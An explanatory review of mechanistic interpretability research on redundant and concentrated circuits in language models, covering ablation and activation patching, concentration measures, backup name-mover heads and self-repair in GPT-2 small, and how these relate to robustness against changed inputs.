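# Redundant and Concentrated Circuits in Neural Networks and Their Robustness to Changed Inputs

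## Circuits, redundancy and the question of robustness

A neural network learns its behaviours from data, and its designers do not assign them to particular parts. After training, some behaviours depend on a handful of parts, while others depend on many, some of which can stand in for others. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains networks through their internal parts, has methods for telling these cases apart. In engineering, redundancy protects against the loss of a part, as when an aircraft has a spare hydraulic system. Networks in use rarely lose parts, but they do receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, such as a typing error, a misleading sentence or an image altered to cause a mistake. It is an open question whether a behaviour that depends on few parts breaks more easily under such inputs than one that depends on many.

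The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". A language model continues text by giving every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable word. The logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so it is positive when the model prefers the right name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes such sentences. The real mechanism is complicated, so it helps to start by comparing two imaginary networks, one in which a single attention head supplies the right name and one in which four heads do.

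### Heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as a plain encoding of the token, and at any depth it is the sum of that encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream is a shared channel between layers and does no processing of its own. Layers read from it by multiplying it by a matrix and write to it by adding a vector.

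Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks do the reading and writing. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a weight for each earlier token, reads from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and writes the mixture into the current token's stream. In the imaginary one-head network, the head at the final word "to" puts nearly all its weight on "Mary" and copies that name forward, which raises the name's logit. An MLP block works on each token separately and passes its vector through a layer of simple units called neurons.

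Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Later layers receive only the sum, so four heads that each write a quarter of a vector have the same effect as one head that writes all of it, and nothing in the architecture favours either arrangement.

Heads and neurons are convenient units, though not always natural ones. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that individual neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated things. A function that looks spread across many heads may look compact in a better set of units, and the number of components counted always depends on the units the experimenter chooses.

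### Circuits and how researchers find them

A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. For the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues found a circuit made up of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to steer the attention of three heads near the end of the network, called name movers, away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy the other name. When the researchers disabled the attention heads outside the circuit, the model still produced 87% of its original logit difference. Researchers call this share the circuit's faithfulness.

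Ablating a component means disabling it. The crudest way is to set its output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the output's usual average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, so they instead replaced each output with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The mean preserves the information that a name belongs in this position but removes the information about which name it was.

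Activation patching is more selective and needs a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. Here the clean prompt is the sentence above, and the corrupted prompt replaces "John gave a drink to" with "Mary gave a drink to", which changes the right answer to "John". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes three passes through the network: one on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one in which the experimenter replaces a single component's activation with its value from the other run. Copying a corrupted value into the clean run (noising) shows whether the component was necessary. Copying a clean value into the corrupted run (denoising) shows whether the component is sufficient to restore the clean prompt's answer.

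Noising and denoising can give different results, and redundancy is one reason. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both (an AND gate), noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it. If the third needs only one of them (an OR gate), noising A has no effect because B still carries the clean value, and the experimenter may conclude that A is irrelevant. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*), so they tend to miss redundant components. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the metric or the way the prompt is corrupted can also lead to different conclusions about the same model.

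### Concentration is not the opposite of redundancy

Concentration is the degree to which a behaviour's causal effect depends on few components. Redundancy means having more components that can do a job than the job needs. Simple arithmetic shows why these are not opposite ends of one scale, although people often treat them that way. Suppose the rest of the imaginary network pushes somewhat toward "John", perhaps because that name came last, and the heads have to outweigh that push.

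| Arrangement | Push toward "John" | Logit difference, intact | After ablating one active head |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head adding 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Four heads adding 1 each | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Four heads adding 1 each | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| One head adding 4, with a silent backup | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

If the push toward "John" is weak, any one of the four heads is enough for the right answer, so the network can lose three of them. A strong push requires all four heads, so the behaviour has no redundancy even though it is just as widely distributed. In the last row, one head makes the entire contribution in the intact network, but removing it has little effect because a second head that had been adding nothing now adds 3. This compensation by later components is called self-repair.

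The table also shows that redundancy depends on how success is measured. Removing any one of the four heads always changes the logit difference by 1, but in the second row the answer stays correct. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore warn against all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy, which can make a component that contributes look unimportant when removing it does not push the result across the threshold.

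Chen and colleagues looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small on the same name task. They sorted the connections into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, where contributions sum, and then cut either one or two connections into the same component. In AND gates, one cut did about as much damage as two. In OR gates, a single cut had little effect, and in ADDER gates, two cuts did much more damage than one. They found that OR gates almost always join heads with the same function, whereas AND gates tend to join heads with different functions. The sorting depends on comparing noising and denoising circuits of equal size, which could misclassify some connections, but the cuts had the effects expected for each type of gate.

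Larger models show both patterns at once. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of "universal" heads in Llama and Qwen models, mostly in the first two layers, whose ablation harms many unrelated tasks and often leaves the model repeating itself. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for groups of heads whose joint removal makes a model's storytelling resemble aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. A classifier scored the resemblance, and the search discarded every head that a group could do without. Restoring any one head in a finished group brought the score back to the threshold or below. This is consistent with the heads sharing responsibility, but a search that trims its groups to the minimum will produce this result by design.

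### Four ways an input can change

An adversarial perturbation is an input change chosen to cause the largest possible error within a stated size limit. In images, the change can be nearly invisible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a bird photograph that looks almost the same after a perturbation of size 0.015. Natural corruption, such as blur and sensor noise in images or a typo that turns "John" into "Jhon", is not chosen to maximize error, but it can still cause errors. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) cites earlier work in which changed characters and swapped words degraded language systems across tasks.

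A spurious cue is a feature that correlated with the right answer in training but did not determine it. Suppose the right name nearly always came first in the training sentences. If the right name is Mary, a head that copies the first name would then succeed on "Mary and John" and fail on "John and Mary". Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants by their hide rather than their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) examines small transformers in which one head learned the shortcut early in training while a second learned the true rule. Models with two heads per layer developed their first rule-following head at epoch 960 on average, compared with epoch 3,226 for models with one. The runs varied so much (standard deviations of 1,331 and 3,605) that the size of the advantage is uncertain.

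Finally, the wording or format of a prompt can change while the task stays the same. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) lists high sensitivity to prompt variations among the known weaknesses of language models. Their internal circuits may be more stable than that suggests, at least in narrow cases. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method for finding the backup heads of the Mary-and-John circuit. The method ranked these heads almost as well under two reworded templates as under the standard one, scoring 0.93 and 0.92 compared with 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

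### Surviving a removal and surviving an input

Let *m*(*x*, *S*) be the logit difference on input *x* when only the components in *S* are working, and let *N* be the set of all components. Removal robustness describes how *m*(*x*, *N* without *K*) changes as the ablated set *K* grows and the input stays fixed. Input robustness describes how *m*(*x*′, *N*) changes as *x*′ moves away from *x* and every component keeps working. Both quantities equal *m*(*x*, *N*) before any change is made, but neither determines the other.

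In the earlier example, the network can lose three of its four heads and still answer correctly. Suppthe sentence "Mary had a good day" is now added before John hands over the drink, so that both names occur twice. If all four heads depend on the signal that marks the repeated name, they may all start copying "John". Each then contributes −1 instead of 1, and the logit difference falls from 3.5 to −4.5, as it would if a single head that had contributed 4 were reversed. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when spare components fail together because they share a weakness. If each head used a different signal and the new sentence reversed only one of them, the logit difference would be 1.5 and the answer would still be right. Spare components protect against a changed input to the extent that they depend on different features of it. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates join heads of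 the same function, which is a little discouraging because such heads may well share their inputs, though the experiment did not test whether they do.

Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on GPT-2 small. Ablating all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. Adding a natural sentence that mentioned the right name a second time lowered it by about 65%, from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases instead of 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the other name instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not explain the errors. A behaviour can therefore survive the loss of its main output heads and still be disrupted by one ordinary sentence. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the ablation targeted the copying stage, while the added sentence targeted the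 earlier detection of duplicates. Wang and colleagues also say that they do not fully understand what happens inside the model on these examples.

A model can also depend heavily on individual heads and still handle varied inputs. The universal heads in Llama and Qwen are indispensable, yet these models cope with a wide range of everyday prompts. An ablation can put a head into a state that no prompt produces, so a head whose removal breaks the model may still work reliably on every input the model receives. The place where a patch has the largest effect may also be the wrong place for a repair. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* tested adapters, small trained modules meant to help the network handle perturbed text, and found that they did the most damage in the layers identified by patching.

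### Two intuitions and the evidence that could settle them

If a single head carries a behaviour, an input that misdirects that head breaks the behaviour, and any noise in the head goes straight to the output. When four heads share the behaviour and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel. If each head makes a useful contribution of 1 and has an error with a typical size of 1, the useful contributions add up to 4, but the combined error has a typical size of only 2, because the variances add.

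Many weak carriers, however, can give an attacker more to exploit. Instead of relying on independent errors, an attacker can look for an input that moves all four heads in the same harmful direction. If each shifts by 1, the total shift is 4, enough to overturn a logit difference of 3.5, whereas a single strong head that shifts by 1 leaves a difference of 2.5. This comparison assumes that a weak head is as easy to move as a strong one. If a head with a quarter of the influence also moves only a quarter as far, the attacker gains nothing from the spread. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) makes a similar point about ablation. In theoretical models where idle circuits each add a little interference, the interference mostly cancels, but an adversary who can choose which idle circuits to ablate can keep only the interference of one sign and let it accumulate. The toy models in *Adversarial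 Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also generally became easier to attack as superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions, increased. That result bears on redundancy only indirectly, because features that interfere with one another are not spare copies of one another.

Ablation experiments, by far the most common kind, measure robustness to the removal of components, so they cannot settle the question of robustness to changed inputs on their own. Mathematical models can show under which assumptions spreading a function across components helps or hurts. The most direct evidence comes from training experiments that change how concentrated a behaviour is, keep its performance on ordinary inputs fixed, and then alter the inputs. The reverse design trains a network to resist adversarial inputs and then examines how its circuits changed. *Representational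 Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses this reverse design, with matched training runs from one starting model and a check for redundant computation that could make a circuit look simpler than it is. Comparisons among circuits in existing models can include more cases, but those circuits differ in many respects besides concentration. Tracing a failure to particular components can show that redundant components failed together on a given input, but not how often that happens.

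## How concentration is measured

To test whether concentrated behaviours are more fragile, researchers first need to measure concentration. One way is to measure the causal effect of every component and calculate how unevenly the total is spread across them. The other is to rank the components, keep only the highest-ranked, and count how many are needed to restore the behaviour. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same network, and both depend on the experimenter's choice of prompts, units and scoring method.

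### Shares of the total effect

Suppose an experimenter ablates each component in turn and records how far the logit difference falls. Dividing each fall by the sum of all the falls gives that component's share of the total effect, *s*. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to describe how far a few firms dominate a market, adds up the squared shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an index *H* of 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. Ten components with equal shares give 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The inverse, 1/*H*, is easier to interpret because it is the effective number of components, meaning the number of equally strong components that would produce the same index. It is about 1.5 in the first case and 10 in the second.

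Some components push against the right answer, and their negative effects would cancel positive ones in the sum unless the experimenter takes absolute values or treats the two directions separately. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) examines a language model in which some heads favour a counterfactual answer and others the factual one. Two heads supplied 33% and 37% of the total push toward the factual answer. Those two shares add 0.25 to the index, so the effective number is at most about four, however the other heads divide the remaining 30%.

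A second summary is the share of components needed to reach 90% of the total effect, counting from the largest down. This is two out of three in the first example above and nine out of ten in the second. Small effects add very little to *H* because the shares are squared, but the 90% count depends heavily on them. For example, if one component has a share of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the effective number is 3.9, but reaching 90% takes 41 of the 51 components.

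Real networks can have long tails of this kind. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* splits the activations of GPT-2 small into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. On the name task, 48 of the 1,612 active features accounted for half of the estimated effect, but it took 343 features to account for 90%.

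The choice of units matters as much as the choice of summary. The Hoyer index rescales the effective number so that 0 means all components have equal shares and 1 means one component holds the entire share. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) applies it to the 12 heads in a layer of an image-recognition transformer and compares them with random groupings of the same dimensions. The real heads scored only slightly higher than the random groups, a difference well within the variation across the dataset. Individual channels scored much higher, so the computation was fairly concentrated in channels but hardly concentrated in heads.

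None of these numbers measures redundancy. The two four-head arrangements in the earlier table both have an index of 0.25, although one can lose three heads and the other cannot lose any. Self-repair can also make the recorded effects too small, as *HydraHead* (2026) points out.

### Circuit size at a fixed faithfulness

The second method usually works with edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches a later component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. The experimenter ranks the edges, leaves the top *k* at their values from the clean prompt, and gives all the others their values from the corrupted prompt. With *Y* as the logit difference, faithfulness at *k* edges is

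*F*(*k*) = [*Y*(circuit) − *Y*(corrupt)] / [*Y*(clean) − *Y*(corrupt)]

If the clean prompt gives 3.5, the corrupted prompt −3.5 and the circuit 2.8, *F* is 6.3/7, or 0.9. Circuit size is the smallest *k* at which *F*(*k*) reaches a chosen target. *F* is negative if the circuit's result is further from the right answer than the corrupted prompt's, and it exceeds 1 if the missing edges had counted against the right answer.

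Ranking the edges exactly would take a separate forward pass for each edge on each prompt. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes show how much each edge's activation changes between the two prompts. The backward pass gives the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference responds to a small change in that activation. An edge's score is the activation change multiplied by the gradient, so a change of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 give a score of 0.6. The experimenter then keeps the *k* edges with the highest absolute scores.

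This estimate assumes that the logit difference keeps changing at the same rate as the activation changes. Suppose an edge's activation is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one. The logit difference rises one for one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays constant. Patching in the corrupted value would lower the logit difference by 1, but the gradient at the clean prompt is zero, so the edge scores zero. A variant called EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Here the gradient is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the correct value.

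Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the plain average in EAP-IG can give too much weight to stretches where the activation hardly changes, because an activation need not move evenly as the input moves. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation moves in that step. They prove that when the contributions of several branches simply add up, CEAP ranks the branches in the same order as patching each one would, which EAP-IG does not guarantee.

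According to *HydraHead*, attribution patching is accurate enough to rank heads but not to measure the absolute size of their effects. This is acceptable for *F*(*k*), because the estimates are used only to rank heads and the resulting circuit is then tested directly. It is a greater problem for the Herfindahl index, which depends on the effect sizes.

The experimenter has to choose the target, and that choice can affect which of two circuits counts as smaller. In this invented example, network A has a few strong edges and many weak ones, while network B has more edges of moderate strength.

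| Edges kept | *F*, network A | *F*, network B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 800 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 1,600 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 3,200 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

At a target of 80%, A needs 200 edges and B needs 400, so A looks more concentrated. At 90%, A needs 1,600 and B needs 800, and at 95%, A needs 3,200 while B still needs 800. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* reports a similar reversal between normally and adversarially trained GPT-2 models. Circuit size at a single target is therefore weak evidence about concentration unless the networks rank in the same order at several targets.

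*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes a quick way to find the size by binary search over the sorted edges. The search can overshoot if *F* does not rise steadily, which may happen when an added edge makes the correct answer less likely. Fixing the size in advance is riskier. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), EAP selected circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's edges on different wordings of the name task. Their faithfulness ranged from −0.85 to 0.42, so none reproduced even half of the behaviour.

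### Learned gates and overlapping sub-circuits

Edge attribution scores every edge with the rest of the network intact. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted all the heads together. They froze the model's weights, multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and fitted the gates so that the model predicted the task's text as well as possible. Because a head that makes no difference could end up with any gate value, they fitted the gates twice more from the same starting point, once with mild pressure toward 1 and once toward 0. A head is facilitating if its gate stays high both times, interfering if its gate stays low both times (removing the head improves performance), and irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure.

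They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using ten random seeds for each model and task. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

| Task | Facilitating heads | Irrelevant heads | Facilitating in every seed | Facilitating in at least one seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
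| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

The remaining tenth or so of the heads were interfering or had no clear role. Mathematics used about twice as many facilitating heads as the other tasks, which Nam and colleagues attribute to its greater complexity. To check the categories, they switched heads off in order of their scores. Performance fell when facilitating heads were switched off, rose when interfering heads were, and barely changed for irrelevant ones.

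The last two columns are more informative about redundancy than the first two. On syntax, a single fit needs about a quarter of the heads, but almost no head is necessary in all ten fits, and around 70% are useful in at least one. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sub-circuits that overlap only slightly and are each sufficient for the task. Two interchangeable heads would produce this pattern, because a fit that is pushed to close gates could close either one at random. Mathematics has many more heads that are necessary in every fit, so it seems to leave less room for substitution. The gap between the columns probably overstates the redundancy, though, because some fits may be worse than others and "at least one of ten" also counts a head that scored high once by accident.

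In a further experiment, the researchers fitted gates that destroyed a model's ability to infer a task from examples but preserved its ability to follow a written instruction for the same task. On a task left out of the fitting, accuracy with examples fell to zero, while accuracy with instructions stayed well above zero in most cases. The reverse also worked, but the separation was uneven. For turning singular nouns into plurals, gates meant to preserve the use of examples lowered accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%, but gates meant to preserve instruction following lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. The two sub-circuits apparently share some heads.

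### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A count of important components is weak evidence about a particular behaviour if the same components are important for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this overlap on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the name task and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

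Such circuits were consistent across prompts. With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for an individual prompt. On most tasks, ablating the task circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. With another scoring method, relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points.

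Individual neurons showed the opposite pattern. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered performance by 29.4 points more than ablating those of other tasks under EAP-IG, but the shared circuit covered a median of only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a prompt. Li and Subramani found similar results for sparse-autoencoder features, which they tested in one model.

Both results complicate any measurement of concentration. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, so a small circuit of heads and blocks may consist mostly of components used in every task. For neurons, averaging over a thousand prompts can make a behaviour look widely distributed even though each prompt uses only a few neurons. If one prompt depends entirely on neuron A and another entirely on neuron B, the effective number is 1 for each prompt but 2 for their average. Computing the index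 for each prompt and then averaging the results avoids this problem.

The scoring method affected which components were included in a circuit more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task overlapped by 0.23.

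### How much the result depends on the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample and ask how much it varies. When they patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly on the name task, an edge's effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP scores, which approximate these effects using gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Some of the variation therefore comes from the model, and the approximation adds more.

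They then drew new samples from the same prompts and repeated the discovery procedure with EAP-IG. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. The method's settings also affected circuit size. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven configurations for a task about comparing years produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, but their sizes ranged from 10 to 28. A similar difference in circuit size between two behaviours would be hard to interpret unless both circuits were found with the same settings.

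The evidence is mixed on whether rewording a prompt changes the circuit. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, higher than for simple resampling. Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between two groups of sentence templates when GPT-2 small made verbs agree with their subjects. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase that task, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If the model does use different circuits for different templates, pooling the templates would make a behaviour look more widely distributed than it is on any one template.

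Wu and colleagues also traced most of the very poor faithfulness scores on some individual prompts to the definition of the score. When the clean and corrupted prompts produce nearly the same logit difference, the denominator of *F* is close to zero, so a small error changes the score greatly. A circuit that falls 0.5 short of the full model's logit difference has a faithfulness of 0.93 when the denominator is 7, but 0 when the denominator is 0.5. CEAP gave circuits at least as stable under resampling as those from EAP-IG, and often more so, but it did not remove the differences between templates.

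*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the components that are selected consistently when the dataset changes. Its procedure deletes each example with a fixed probability *p*, runs any existing discovery method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs select it, and stays out if more than τ of the runs reject it. Otherwise the procedure abstains and leaves the component out as unstable.

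The guarantee follows from the random deletions. If someone changes *r* examples, the chance that a run deletes all of them is *p*ʳ. The change does not affect such a run, so the vote for a component can fall by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. With the settings for images, *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, one changed example can lower a vote of 95% to no less than 55%, which is still a majority. Two changes could lower it to 31%, so the guarantee covers only one. Covering 59 changes at the same τ would require deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only for large datasets.

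On GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges on the name task and 75% fewer on the year task. Ordinary circuits can therefore include many edges that depend on which examples the experimenter used. But certification may make a network look more concentrated than it is. If two interchangeable components alternate in the ranking from run to run, each receives about half the votes and the procedure drops both.

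The gains on images are harder to judge. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the full network scored 7% and the certified circuits 94%. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of the class for which they had found it, so pruning could also raise the score simply by biasing the network toward that class. The certificate covers changes to the set of examples used to find the circuit, but does not guarantee that the circuit or the network will handle a perturbed image correctly.

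### Attention patterns as a shortcut

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether a circuit's heads can be identified by what they attend to, without these calculations, on four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters each. For each attention pattern, Xu selected the heads that showed it most strongly, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with that from doing the same to random heads in the same layers.

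In the name task, one head in Pythia 1B attended about 20 times as strongly to the right name as to the other name, as a name mover should. Yet ablating the top five such heads raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, which is within the range for ablating random heads. Ablating heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 points. On a task about which of two people lives in which city, ablating the five heads that best fitted the expected pattern raised Pythia's accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five mainly attended to the first token of the prompt, and their output apparently interfered with the task.

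There are two reasons for some caution about these figures. First, Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, far fewer than Wang and colleagues found on nearly the same task, so the set-ups must differ in some important way. Second, the name-mover-like heads in Pythia matter more than ablating them alone suggested. Ablating the heads that attend to the repeated name lowered accuracy by 33 points, but ablating both groups together lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name.

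## Backup components that ablation overlooks

GPT-2 small contains the best-documented example of heads that look unimportant until other heads are removed. They belong to the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences, a task called indirect object identification (IOI) because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues found them while checking whether their circuit was complete.

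### The circuit and its eight backups

At the second "John", the circuit's two duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Two induction heads, which normally continue repeated patterns, supply the same information by another route. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry it to the final word, "to", where it makes the three name movers attend less to "John".

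Wang and colleagues checked that the name movers copy names in general by passing the internal representations of many names directly through each head's weights. The same name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to the right name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident mistake produces a high loss in training.

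Nearly every stage has several heads of the same kind, so the researchers ablated all three name movers to look for copies they had missed. They then searched again and found other heads that had started to affect the output directly, and called the eight strongest of these "backup name movers". Only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers before the ablation. Of the others, two had copied both names equally, one had favoured the first "John", and one had seemed to copy the subject of each clause. The researchers chose to stop at eight, so other heads may do some of the same work.

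*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeats the experiment and shows where the logit difference comes from before and after ablation. A head's direct contribution is the amount its own output adds to the logit difference.

| Source | Intact network | Primary name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three primary name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
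| Logit difference from all sources | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The heads' contributions do not add up exactly to the last row because other parts of the network also contribute. The three primary heads had supplied 2.52 of the logit difference, but ablating them lowered it by only 0.28, so later parts of the network compensated for about 89% of the loss within the same forward pass. The drop was 11% of the original difference, compared with the 5% that Wang and colleagues found, but the two experiments used different prompts and kinds of ablation.

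The documented backups account for only about half of the compensation among the heads. Their contribution rose by 1.11, while the contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, going from opposing the right answer to supporting it. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks heads by how much their direct contribution changes, one negative name mover repeatedly appears in the top eight. Some of the repair may therefore come from heads that stop pushing against the right name, rather than from spare heads that copy it.

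### The Hydra effect and layer normalisation

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They ablated entire attention layers while a model recalled facts, and measured how much each layer then contributed to the logit of the most likely next word. When they removed one attention layer, another compensated. Most ablations affected only a few later layers, which suggests the response is fairly local.

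McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely word. If these layers lower it more when earlier layers raise it more, then removing an earlier layer's contribution also reduces how much the late layers lower the logit. This could offset part of the removal without any backup component.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* credits *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) with identifying two further mechanisms, anti-erasure and layer normalisation. In anti-erasure, a component that normally removes part of a signal removes less of it after an ablation. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before later parts of the network read it. Suppose the components push toward the right name with a total strength of 5, of which one head supplies 2, and the final normalisation divides by 2, giving a logit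 difference of 2.5. Without the head, the total is 3, and the logit difference would be 1.5 if the divisor stayed the same. But the stream is now smaller, so the divisor might fall to 1.5, which gives a logit difference of 2. The smaller divisor recovers half of the drop even though no other component changed its output.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how much of the backups' response comes from this rescaling by repeating the ablations with every divisor fixed at its value in the intact network. The backups' importance still grew 81% as much as before, so rescaling accounts for about a fifth of the original growth. Most of the rest must come from changes in what the heads write.

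### AND, OR and ADDER arrangements

Two heads in an OR arrangement are a simple example of why the usual tests miss redundancy. In this table, 1 means that a head carries its value from the clean prompt, and 0 means that it carries its value from the corrupted prompt. The last three columns give the output of a component that reads both heads.

| Head A | Head B | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
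| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising one head moves the gate from the top row to a middle row, which changes the AND output but not the OR output. Denoising one head moves the gate from the bottom row to a middle row, which changes the OR output but not the AND output. Either change shifts the ADDER output by 1. Chen and colleagues use these differences to sort a circuit's connections. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

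The search procedure also affects which heads end up in the circuit. A search that removes connections one at a time, starting with head A of an OR pair, drops A because the output doesn't change, then keeps head B because the output now depends on it. Starting with B would keep A instead. A gradient-based search can miss both heads because a small change to either has no effect while the other is intact.

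A circuit can be highly faithful and still leave out backup components. Chen and colleagues give the example of an output that adds two results, one from A₁ AND A₂ and the other from A₃ OR A₄. The smallest circuit that fully reproduces this output contains A₁, A₂ and only one of A₃ and A₄, so it omits a working component. To destroy the output, an experimenter would have to remove A₃, A₄ and either A₁ or A₂.

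Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness. They ablate the same set of heads *K* in the circuit and in the full model, and compare the logit differences that remain:

incompleteness = |*F*(circuit without *K*) − *F*(model without *K*)|

Here *F* is the average logit difference. If a circuit includes A₃ but omits A₄, ablating A₃ destroys that part of the circuit's output, while A₄ still produces it in the full model. The 26-head IOI circuit stayed close to the full model when Wang and colleagues ablated random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst possible set, they found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit was still incomplete even with the eight backups.

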